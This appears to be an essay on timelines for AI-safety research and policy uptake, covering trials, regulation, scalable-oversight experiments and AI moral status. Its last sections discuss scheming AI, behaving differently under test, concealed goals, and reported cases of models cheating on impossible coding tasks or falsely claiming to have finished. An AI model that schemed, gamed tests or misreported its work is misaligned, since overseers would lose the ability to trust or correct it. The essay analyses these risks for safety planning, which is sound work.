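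Researchers running a continuous trial will also want to look at the results as they arrive. Checking ten times at the usual 5% level raises the risk of a false positive to about 19%, so they have to set a stricter threshold in advance.

The proposal for regular trials applies only if companies can largely reverse their release decisions. If a trial finds a danger in a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company can strengthen the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But a company can't recall a model whose weights it has published. Regular trials are also too slow if intolerable harm could happen between two of them.

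### Phased rollouts and existing records

Companies often release a product to some users before others, and researchers can compare the two groups before the rest get it. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considers this an underused and fairly cheap opportunity, because many companies can't give a new product to everyone at once anyway. It also avoids much of the recruitment work, since the participants are real users.

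Suppose an AI tutor reaches schools in the north in January and schools in the south in July. Between January and July, average scores rise by 6 points in the north and 4 in the south. The estimated effect of the tutor is the difference, 2 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Two of the studies Vivalt collected used it to estimate the effects of school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food assistance.

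The estimate is right only if scores would have risen equally in both regions without the tutor. It is wrong if northern schools were already improving faster, which researchers can check in older scores, or if the company chose the most enthusiastic schools first. Choosing the order by lottery solves this problem at almost no cost, but the company has to agree before the rollout begins.

In this example the comparison with schools that have no tutor lasts only six months. To measure slower effects, a company can keep a small random group on the old version for longer. Facebook found the reversal in its quality experiment because it treated the two groups differently for two years. Even one per cent of a service with 50 million users is 500,000 people, far more than any of the companion trials enrolled. The company has to maintain two versions, however. It may also be withholding an improvement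 or continuing a harm, so such a study needs ethical review and a rule for stopping early.

Sometimes an outside event separates the groups. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, teams that kept good records of their work could compare the weeks before, during and after. This shows the effect of suddenly losing a model, not of never having had it.

Using existing records saves the most time because the study period has already passed. If a platform has logged three years of companion use, and users have consented, researchers can look for three-year effects within weeks. The records cover only products people have already used and outcomes someone measured. Users also chose how much to use the product, so comparing heavier and lighter users may mislead unless something like a rollout or an outage gave similar people different access.

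### AI help inside a study

AI can speed up the labour in a human study without changing what the study measures. If a person needs five hours to transcribe a one-hour interview, a hundred interviews would take 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. AI could transcribe them in a day. It can also screen volunteers as they reply, and write the analysis code before the sessions end so that the team can run it on the final day.

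Errors matter most when they differ between groups. Suppose 10% of people in each group develop a problem, and an AI system reads their diaries to find these cases. If it finds 90% of them in one group and 70% in the other, the measured rates will be 9% and 7%, suggesting an effect that doesn't exist. This could happen if people who talk to a chatbot every day begin to describe their feelings differently. Human readers can catch this by checking a random sample of diaries from each group without knowing which group each diary came from.

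Fast analysis also makes it easy to try hundreds of comparisons and report the most striking one. The team should therefore register its main analysis in advance.

The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested using AI agents as extra participants in pilots. An agent could attempt every task overnight and find unclear instructions or loopholes in the scoring. Its results would be a poor guide to how hard people would find the tasks, since a capable agent might easily complete tasks that Active Site's novices failed.

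### Which method to try first

It makes sense to start with the methods that weaken the evidence least:

1. Look for existing records and past rollouts that could answer the question. This takes weeks, and even a poor answer can improve the design of a new study.
2. Use AI for the labour, overlap the phases and join a standing trial if there is one.
3. Ask companies to randomise the order of their next rollout, or to keep a small group on the old version.
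4. Use a surrogate outcome, preferably one that has predicted the same late outcome for similar products.
5. Rely on simulated participants alone only if the decision can't wait for any human data. As a way of choosing what to test, simulation can come first.

Suppose a regulator has 14 months to decide whether to restrict a type of AI companion over a feared effect that takes two years to appear. Records might show whether long-term users differ from new ones, but not why. Faster labour and overlapping phases could save several months, but the two-year wait would still run past the deadline. A randomised rollout starting within two months could provide nearly a year of exposure before the decision. A surrogate index could then estimate the two-year effect from the first-year changes, if there are records connecting such changes to two-year outcomes.

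A study still has to run its full length when a wrong answer would do serious harm that is hard to reverse and any of these is true:

- No records connect the early measure with the late outcome in similar people.
- The product could plausibly cause the late harm in a way that early measures would miss, as the drugs in CAST did.
- The harm comes from long exposure, and too few people have had that exposure for researchers to study them.

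If the study measures people after three months, a year and two years, the regulator can use the early results for a provisional rule and revise it when the two-year result arrives. Researchers can then check how well the early measures predicted the two-year result and decide whether they can use a shorter study for the next companion.

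## How long people take to understand results and act on them

A regulator who receives the three-month results of a companion study still needs time to decide what to do about them. The deferral test represents this uptake time as a single number, U, but uptake involves several steps, and AI can shorten some of them much more than others.

Someone in the right office has to notice the result. Specialists then check it, perhaps by repeating a key measurement. Decision-makers have to understand what it means for their choice and agree on a response with everyone else who has a say. They may also need legal authority, which can depend on a vote, a public consultation or a notice period. Finally, staff carry out the decision, for example by hiring inspectors or switching on a safeguard.

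The table divides an invented six-month uptake time into these steps.

| Step | Weeks today | Weeks with AI help | What AI does not shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 | 0.2 | very little |
| Checking | 5 | 2 | repeating a measurement |
| Understanding | 3 | 2 | officials reading and asking questions |
| Agreeing | 5 | 4 | meetings between people who want different things |
| Gaining authority | 6 | 6 | notice periods, consultations and votes |
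| Carrying out | 5 | 3 | hiring, installation and inspection |
| Total | 26 | 17.2 | |

AI saves almost nine weeks here, more than half of them in noticing and checking. Agreeing and gaining authority take ten of the remaining 17 weeks. In practice, steps can overlap, since a ministry can open a consultation while specialists are still checking the result. Steps can also repeat, as when specialists have to recheck the data after an objection during the consultation.

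### Seventeen years from evidence to practice

The best-known figure for uptake comes from medicine, where people often say that evidence takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that few measured the same thing. Three sources reported 17 years, but each timed a different part of the path from laboratory to patient. The most cited, by Balas and Boren, added up average delays from separate studies of different stages. It was the only one of the 23 papers that followed evidence all the way into practice.

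As Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) explain in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Balas and Boren (2000) looked at nine areas of medicine and found that use of a proven practice rose by about 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, half of eligible patients benefit after 15.6 years, somewhat less than the 17 years for which Balas and Boren are cited. The evidence took 6.3 of those years to get into reviews and textbooks, and doctors took the other 9.3 to use it that widely. Balas and Boren's paper predates smartphones and social media, yet 77 of the 135 recent articles that Thomson and colleagues checked cited it for the 17-year gap.

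The time also varies widely around the average. Morris and colleagues describe how clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence would have supported them. Doctors widely used another drug, lidocaine, for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. In one set of British guidelines, the typical cited paper was eight years old and the oldest was 49.

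The 17-year figure is therefore a poor input to the deferral test, because it describes thousands of doctors changing their habits one by one, whereas a regulator or an AI company may need only a few people to make one decision. The division into 6.3 years before the evidence was in the textbooks and 9.3 years after is more useful. Most of the delay came in the second period, so it would have remained even if AI had put the evidence in front of every doctor on the day of publication.

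Some of the earlier delay looks easier to remove. Morris and colleagues cite a study of AIDS trials from 1986 to 1996, in which researchers typically took 1.4 years from completing a trial to submitting a paper, and journals took another 0.8 years to publish it. AI can do much of the analysis and writing that comes before submission. Clear explanation may also help a result spread. A paper introducing a new statistical technique to medicine took four to six years to receive 25 citations, while an article explaining techniques to doctors could receive 500 in the same period.

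### The Pfizer vaccine meeting

A formal decision can move quickly when almost everyone wants it to. An advisory panel of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, met to discuss the first COVID-19 vaccine 31 days after the first announcement that it worked.

| Period in 2020 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 18 November | 9 | collecting safety data and completing the final analysis |
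| 18 to 20 November | 2 | submitting the application |
| 20 November to 10 December | 20 | FDA review and notice of the meeting |

On 9 November, Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced that their COVID-19 vaccine was more than 90% effective, based on 94 cases. They could not yet apply for emergency authorisation because the FDA required more safety data, which they expected to have in the third week of November. On 18 November they reported that they had those data and that the final analysis, based on 170 cases, put efficacy at 95%. They applied on 20 November, and that same day the FDA scheduled a panel meeting for 10 December to discuss emergency use, according to Reuters' *FDA panel to discuss emergency use of Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine* (2020).

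The first nine days were thus mostly part of the research, and uptake itself took about three weeks. One possible reason for the delay, suggested by MacAskill and Moorhouse in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is that the FDA has to publish notice of an advisory meeting at least 15 days ahead. Another, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Schedules COVID-19 Vaccine Review for Dec. 10. 2020* (2020), is that FDA staff needed the time to evaluate the application thoroughly.

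AI could have shortened the evaluation but not the notice period. If it had analysed the whole application in a day but the FDA had still published its notice on 20 November, the panel could not have met before 5 December, saving only five days. With the same fast analysis and a notice published on 9 November, when the FDA knew roughly when the application would come, the panel could have met on 24 November, saving 16 days.

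Britain's regulator had been reviewing the trial data as they came in, and authorised the vaccine on 2 December. The FDA authorised it on 11 December, the day after its advisory panel met. The panel's advice was not binding, though the FDA usually follows it.

The FDA had one product to judge, a large and clear effect, experienced reviewers and the legal power to act. Few decisions about AI will be made in such favourable conditions. A planner might use three weeks as an optimistic value of U for a regulator in a similar position, and should allow much longer for one that would first need a new law.

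### Laws, treaties and terms of office

The European Union's AI Act is one example of how long a new law can take to apply. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years later. Its bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, 45 months after the proposal. Rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, applied from August 2025, after 51 months. Most of the remaining rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems.

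ChatGPT came out 19 months after the EU AI Act was proposed. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. AI could have drafted those rules in an afternoon, but members of the European Parliament and national governments would still have had to settle their disagreements about them, and companies would still have had a year between the Act coming into force and the rules applying to them.

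The AI Act is only one law, and an unusually broad one, so it doesn't show how long legislation typically takes. Whether a government takes days or years to act depends mainly on whether it already has the legal authority. The US directive that made Fable 5 unavailable in June 2026 needed no new law because export controls already existed.

Treaties can also take much longer than their final negotiations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the text of the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests in less than two weeks, and it was in force by that October. But they had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so the negotiators already knew each other's positions and the arguments about inspection. A later treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because several countries that must ratify it have not. AI could help negotiators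 find a text that everyone prefers to no treaty, but governments would still have to ratify it.

Besides an early start on treaties and training, MacAskill and Moorhouse want the people with the most power over advanced AI, including politicians and company chief executives, to be competent and accountable before the critical decisions arrive. Fixed terms of office make this more pressing. An American president serves four years, so the president for 2028 is already in office, and voters chose that year's House of Representatives in November 2026. A campaign to elect better-informed people could not change who holds those offices until 2029, so for a decision due in 2028 it makes more sense to brief the current holders.

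Some deliberation is also worth the time it takes, because a planner who shortens U by skipping checks may get a quicker decision that is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations and believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Thomson and colleagues note that evidence reached medical practice much faster than usual during the pandemic, but so did unproven treatments such as ivermectin.

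### When AI output outran its readers

In 2026 several fields began to produce work faster than people could absorb it. Monthly submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, or more than one for every five papers. On 1 October arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improves its procedures.

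The limit did not reverse the trend. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit restricts the flow of science to match the time volunteers can spare, even though researchers using AI can now get from a question to a result in days.

Moderators only decide whether a paper is suitable to post, so their overload is weak evidence of how long a government takes to act on a finding. It does show why people without AI can take longer to notice new findings. Reading the abstracts of October's submissions at five minutes each would take about 3,500 hours, or a month's work for 22 people. AI also helps most at this step, since a model can sort all of them in a day.

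Checking papers is harder to hand over to AI than writing them. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers used to take a long, well-written paper as a sign of months of careful work, and that because of AI they no longer can. Kostakos expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers, because people can't read as fast as it writes. Early trials of AI reviewers are encouraging. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes pilots at two computer science conferences, where 92.1% of participants found the AI's feedback helpful and 35.4% of theory-paper authors said it had found gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

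AI reviewers still miss things that people notice. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals and found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only about 46% of the human panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two people. A fourth AI reviewer may therefore add less to a panel than a person would.

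#### Understanding a proof

People can be slow to understand a result even when checking it is nearly instant. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize, signed a declaration in September 2026, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but regard solutions as a means to understanding. After a human breakthrough, mathematicians spend years discussing and simplifying the proof, until students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists say this takes time and human contact, and that AI companies often announce solutions too hastily for anyone to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

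Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), arguing that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept results, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. He thinks a group of people can work out what an AI's proof means after the AI produces it.

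Nguyen's point matters more for policy decisions than it may for mathematics, because most findings about AI safety don't come with a proof that a computer can check. If a trial finds that a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier, an official has to understand how the researchers measured loneliness and whom they studied before deciding whether the finding applies to another product. There are exceptions, such as a broken encryption standard, which an official can decide to replace without understanding why the attack works.

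#### Code review and software releases

The most detailed measurements of human review of AI output come from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer. After ten months, the company had nearly reached the goal. The number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

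| Share of code changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Reviewers approved almost all of the extra changes without comment, and AI reviewed much of the rest. People's capacity for careful review hardly grew, even though the company wanted everything to go faster.

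The share of changes that the company's developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence that an organisation can move much of its checking to AI within a year without a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and that developers chose when to start using AI. The finding also comes from work in which a company can undo a mistake in minutes, which is not possible after publishing a model's weights.

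*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code written with AI tools reached users. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools saved 180% more code changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but the total use of new apps did not. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people had not yet found them.

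Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines output from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra output from one stage does little to make up for a shortage of people at the next. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally, an assumption made here for illustration, the model becomes

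output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work arriving from the stage before and H is human effort. Tripling A raises output by 24%, and even an unlimited A would raise it by only 26%. Tripling A and doubling H raises it 2.3-fold.

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not hold outside software, and neither study observed a policy decision. Still, a ministry that receives three times as many good reports but has the same few people to judge them is in a similar position. If the same elasticity applied there, training a second team of officials would help far more than commissioning more reports.

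### AI advisers

The strongest reply is that all these delays come from people working with little or no help. An AI adviser could read every new paper, pick out the few that matter to a particular minister and rerun the analysis. It could then explain the result in the terms the minister finds clearest and answer follow-up questions at any hour. Two governments could use AI negotiators to compare thousands of draft agreements and find the few that both sides might accept. People would then need time only for the final choice.

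Much of this is plausible, and the AI reviewers of 2026 already do some of the checking. But a minister who understands a finding in an hour instead of a week may still have to wait for a parliamentary vote. People who fully understand the evidence for a rule may also oppose the rule because it would cost them money.

People also take time to learn to use AI well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers completed about 12% more changes when they started using AI and roughly twice as many after nine months. The models improved during those months, so practice may not explain the whole increase. An official who first consults an AI adviser in the week of a crisis would probably get much less from it than one who has used it for a year.

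Building trust may take even longer. An official who can't check an adviser's reasoning can check how often its past advice proved correct. If an adviser makes 300 recommendations that all prove correct, the official can be about 95% confident that it errs less than 1% of the time, because an adviser with a 1% error rate would make 300 correct recommendations in a row only about 5% of the time. An AI can produce 300 recommendations in a day, but if each takes six months to prove right or wrong, the official has to wait six months for the track record, and by then the developer may have replaced the model twice.

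Officials can build part of an AI adviser's track record faster by asking it to forecast events that will happen within days, or to judge past cases whose outcomes were not in its training data. They can also record its advice on current decisions without following it, and compare the outcomes later. These methods give little evidence about its advice on rare decisions, such as arms-control treaties, because governments make too few of them to test it on. An adviser that is excellent at predicting next month's inflation might be poor at judging whether a rival state will cheat on a treaty.

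As with AI forecasts, consulting a second model gives only limited reassurance, because both models may make the same mistakes. For important decisions, it would be sensible to involve at least one human specialist who has seen the original data.

### Handing decisions to AI

If human approval is the slow step, people could let AI decide instead. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how to do this, using "defer" to mean trusting AI with decisions. In the full version, AI systems would do nearly all the work of building their successors, making strategic choices and dealing with outside dangers, such as other countries' AI projects or misuse by terrorists. People would keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. U would shrink almost to nothing for the decisions people had handed over.

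Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even when it may be untrustworthy, sets demanding conditions. The AI must not be scheming (secretly working against the people who rely on it), and it must be competent and well-intentioned on confusing, open-ended questions whose answers people can't easily check. Good performance on checkable tasks may not carry over to such questions, and tests are misleading if the AI behaves differently when it knows it is being tested.

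The hope is that the first AI systems to take over need only be good enough to make their successors more trustworthy, with each generation improving on the last. The essay gives one researcher's rough guess that AI systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. The hard part is knowing whether the start was good.

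The essay warns that handing over to AI in a rush would carry huge risks, and says that buying more time would be much better. But it argues that if no more time is available, handing over may be the best option left. Someone who thinks that situation is likely has a further reason to start preparing now, because tests of whether an AI deserves such trust take time to develop.

People can also hand decisions over to AI one kind at a time. An agency could let AI decide which reports people should review urgently, then let it impose short, reversible restrictions, and keep irreversible decisions for people. Each stage would produce a record before the next began. An agency that started in 2027 might have two years of evidence by 2029, whereas one that waited for a crisis would have to rely on rushed tests.

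### What to prepare in advance

People can finish several steps of uptake before a result exists. The most useful is often agreeing on which results would lead them to act. The account of Active Site's trial for METR recommends that AI companies decide beforehand which findings would require them to switch on safeguards. People argue less about a threshold when they don't yet know which side of it a product will fall on.

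A threshold for acting on a trial's result should allow for chance. Suppose a company agrees that a model is too dangerous if it raises novices' success at a laboratory task from 5% to 15%. If the company acts only when a trial measures a rise of at least 10 percentage points, it will miss a model with exactly that effect about half the time, because the measured rise is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. With 140 people per group, acting on a measured rise of 5 points would catch the same model about 92% of the time and cause a false alarm in about 3% of trials of a model that has no effect.

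Safeguards need to exist before a trial shows that they are necessary. The account for METR estimates that recent filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons took teams of engineers months to build. A company that starts building only after a bad result would have to delay the model or run it unprotected for that long. Building early also lets the company test a filter on real users and adjust it to block fewer legitimate scientific questions. Some safeguards built early will turn out to be unnecessary, so it makes sense to start with the ones that take longest to build.

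Governments can prepare draft rules in the same way. A legislature could let a regulator impose a restriction, with an expiry date and a right of appeal, when a trial crosses the agreed threshold. Lawyers could write the text and hold the consultation now. The restriction might not fit the danger that appears, so the draft should leave the technical details to an annex that the regulator can change. Officials should review the threshold regularly, since a test designed for 2026 models may not suit those of 2029.

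The people who will make the decisions need practice too. Researchers could give a regulator's staff an invented trial result and ask them to decide on it using the real procedures. The exercise would show who lacks authority, which forms are missing and how long each step takes. Planners could then use a measured value of U instead of a guess. The regulator would have to repeat the exercise every year or so because people change jobs.

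For the regulator in the first table, such preparation could matter more than AI help. Suppose briefed officials need one week to understand the result, and the threshold, legal power and safeguards are ready, so agreeing on the decision, gaining authority and carrying it out take one week each. With AI help for noticing and checking, uptake then takes 6.2 weeks instead of 17.2. The study with 3 months of fixed time and 1.2 months of labour would inform a decision after about 5.6 months, within a six-month deferral window. If uptake took six months, the total would be 10.2 months.

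## Which safety questions need an early start

Briefing officials and drafting rules in advance can cut uptake from months to weeks, but they do not shorten a study that has to follow people for two years. A planner has to add up the delays separately for each question, as the table does for eight questions in AI safety. Every duration is an estimate, in months, of the time needed for one useful answer.

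| Question | Fixed time | Labour with AI help | Uptake time | Does the evidence disappear? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term effects of AI companions | 26 | 1 | 12 | Yes, as non-users become rare | Start now |
| AI help to novices and experts in dangerous biology | 6 | 1 | 3 | Partly, as old models and no-AI comparisons become unavailable | Set up a standing trial now |
| Whether people can judge work by AI more capable than they are | 4 | 1 | 2 | Partly, as people gain practice with AI | Start now and repeat |
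| Physical pandemic defences | 18 | 1 | 18 | No | Start now |
| Verification of AI agreements | 40 | 6 | 12 | No, but chip-making may spread to more countries | Start now |
| Law and norms on the moral status of AI systems | 3 | 1 | 36 | Yes, as opinions change | Start surveys and procedures now |
| Alignment experiments run entirely on models | 3 | 1 | 1 | No, if developers keep the models | Most can wait |
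| Alignment theory | 0 | 24 | 6 | No | Start on definitions and leave the proofs |

The companion estimate covers two months of recruitment and two years of follow-up. The biology estimate covers a pilot, approvals and eight weeks of sessions, and its short uptake time assumes the company has already built its safeguards. A trial of pandemic defences has to include a winter, and builders then need time to install the equipment. The 40 months for verification is about the middle of Petrie and Aarne's range for replacing the world's AI chips. The theory figures come from the invented project that starts with definitions and ends with proofs.

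The biology and human-judge studies take 10 and 7 months in total, so both would fit into a one-year deferral window. They still need an early start, because people need the answers before that window opens. Companies are already releasing models that might help someone make a weapon. A company that hands safety research to AI also has to know beforehand whether its staff can recognise bad work, because it can't safely rely on the AI to judge whether the AI's help can be trusted.

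### People judging AI that knows more than they do

Companies train AI partly on people's judgements of its answers, and those judgements become less reliable as the AI becomes more capable than the people judging it. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. To test these methods, they usually pick questions whose answers they know but their participants don't, then count how often participants reach the right answer.

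One method is debate, in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and several alternatives on 507 people recruited online in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about ten little-known topics in science and technology. Participants chose the claim they believed, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

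| How people judged | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning one AI that argued for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Reading a debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Reading a debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate moved people towards the truth, and pooling their votes produced the highest accuracy. Discussion did not help, as groups were right 63.0% of the time before discussing the debate and 62.2% after.

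These scores are still low for a safety method, since guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply that only 92 people judged a debate alone, so their true accuracy could plausibly be between 47% and 68%. GPT-5.2, a weaker model than the debaters, chose correctly 85% of the time before it read any debate. A person who accepted its answer would have done much better than the human judges. Debate is useful when the AI may be trying to mislead people, because it is then unsafe to just accept the AI's answer.

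Earlier experiments were less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people answered hard questions after talking to GPT-4, which got 75% of them right alone. Reading arguments for both answers helped people when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, people searched the web to check GPT-4's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

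Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which people working with AI had done better than people alone or AI alone. They concluded that the participants probably knew some things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight in four games, including debate and finding flaws hidden in code. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. An encouraging result with one model may therefore not hold for a stronger one.

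A method can also stop working because the people change. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied how well people and an AI checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised accuracy to 89.3%, and showing people the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

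The evidence stopped helping once the checkers had more practice. Adding the AI's verdict and confidence had already made people rely on the AI too much, and after more practice it also made the checkers less accurate. An experiment with one session per person would have missed this, so researchers need to train some participants for months and test them repeatedly.

AI judges would be much quicker than human judges, but they are not yet a dependable substitute. Debate lowered the accuracy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%, while it raised GPT-5.2's from 84.9% to 90.4%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges imitating particular kinds of people got 78.5% of COVID-19 claims right after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Researchers can use AI judges to choose which methods to test, but they still need human judges to find out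 how well people will do.

Recruitment is seldom a serious obstacle. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 55% to 65% requires about 370 people per group. Jain and colleagues allowed up to 400 people to work at once on a task that needed 800 hours in total, so the sessions could in principle have finished in an afternoon. The four months in the table are mostly for approval and practice.

Good questions may be the scarcest material for testing human supervision of AI. Once AI surpasses every expert, researchers will no longer be able to ask an expert for the right answer. They could start collecting questions whose answers will become known later, such as the results of experiments still under way, and keep them out of training data. Reusing the same questions with each generation of models would show whether human supervision is getting worse.

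### Readiness for AI with moral status

An AI system has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, for example because it can suffer. There is no agreed test for moral status. Future AI researchers may do much of the philosophy and neuroscience quickly, but legislatures will still take time to pass laws, and nobody will be able to go back to 2026 and ask people what they believed.

Two American surveys provide baselines. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the public when AI might have experiences of its own. The median researcher gave a 25% chance by 2034 and 70% by 2100, while the public's medians were 30% and 60%. More people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

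The Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, has asked Americans similar questions more than once. In 2023, one in five adults thought some AI systems were already sentient. 38% supported giving sentient AI legal rights, and 69% supported banning its development.

The design of an AI product can change people's opinions about whether AI is conscious, regardless of whether the AI feels anything. Kirk and colleagues found that people were more convinced that AI is conscious after a month with a relationship-seeking AI than after a month with a distant one. If AI companions become much more common, the opinions recorded in a 2030 survey will partly reflect how those companions were designed. An annual survey that also records how people use AI would help separate the effect of design from other changes in opinion.

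Some legislators have acted without waiting for the science. A 2024 Utah law forbids public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, managing companies or marrying.

Companies have responded differently. In August 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. That November it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that developers should not build AI that even seems conscious.

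*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names the rights of digital beings as an area where institutional design should start early. Legal change can be much faster when a bill is already in progress, as it was for octopuses and crabs in Britain. In November 2021 a government-commissioned review of the scientific evidence concluded that these animals are sentient. The government added them to an animal sentience bill that Parliament was already considering, and the bill became law the following April. By contrast, the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to coming into force. The 36 months in the table apply when legislators start without a bill.

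A law passed now on the status of AI systems could be wrong in either direction. Denying them any status might permit suffering on an enormous scale, while granting them legal rights too readily could hand power to whoever controls them. Governments could decide now who will assess the evidence and how often, and give any early law an expiry date. They can leave the details of particular rights until they know more about the systems.

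### Experiments run entirely on models

Many alignment experiments have no human participants. For example, researchers might train a model to conceal a goal and then test which methods reveal it. AI agents can write the code and analyse the results, so the time they can't cut is mostly spent on training runs and waiting for chips.

Suppose a project needs 200 training runs, each of which takes a day on 125 chips. With 1,000 chips, eight can run at the same time and the project takes 25 days. With 10,000 chips, 80 can run at the same time, but if the project has five rounds of 40 runs and each round depends on the one before, it still takes five days.

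Experiments that train large models take much longer. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours to train the largest model in its Llama 3.1 family, released in 2024, on up to 16,000 chips. That is at least 80 days of continuous training, so three such runs in sequence would take about eight months. The smallest model in the family needed 1.46 million chip-hours, which would take less than four days on 16,000 chips. Experiments on small models can therefore save months if their results also hold for large ones, but researchers need at least a few large runs to check that.

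More AI labour can lengthen the queue for chips. If AI agents propose ten times as many worthwhile experiments and the supply of chips stays the same, nine in ten will have to wait. Safety researchers may therefore gain more from securing a share of future computing power than from hurrying to run today's experiments by hand.

Most of these experiments can wait, but some have early deadlines. A developer that wants to remove dangerous material from its training data has to choose a method before training starts, months before anyone can use the model. Experiments that test whether the first AI systems to do research are trustworthy also have to finish before those systems take over the work.

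Judging what the results mean may be harder than getting them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that using each generation of AI to help show that the next is safe could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. Developers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests, and somebody has to judge how much that evidence proves.

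Human reviewers are a weak check on such judgements. AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice. It may also make mistakes no person would, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that the test is for scheming. Bowkis and colleagues report that when a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Those tests put models under unusual pressure, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary research. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

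Combining evidence creates another problem, because several reassuring results may share one flaw. If each of five independent tests has a 20% chance of passing a scheming model, all five will pass it about one time in 3,000. But if there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that makes every test pass the model, all five will pass it about one time in ten, even if each test's overall chance of passing it is still 20%. A shared flaw is more likely if copies of one model design all five tests.

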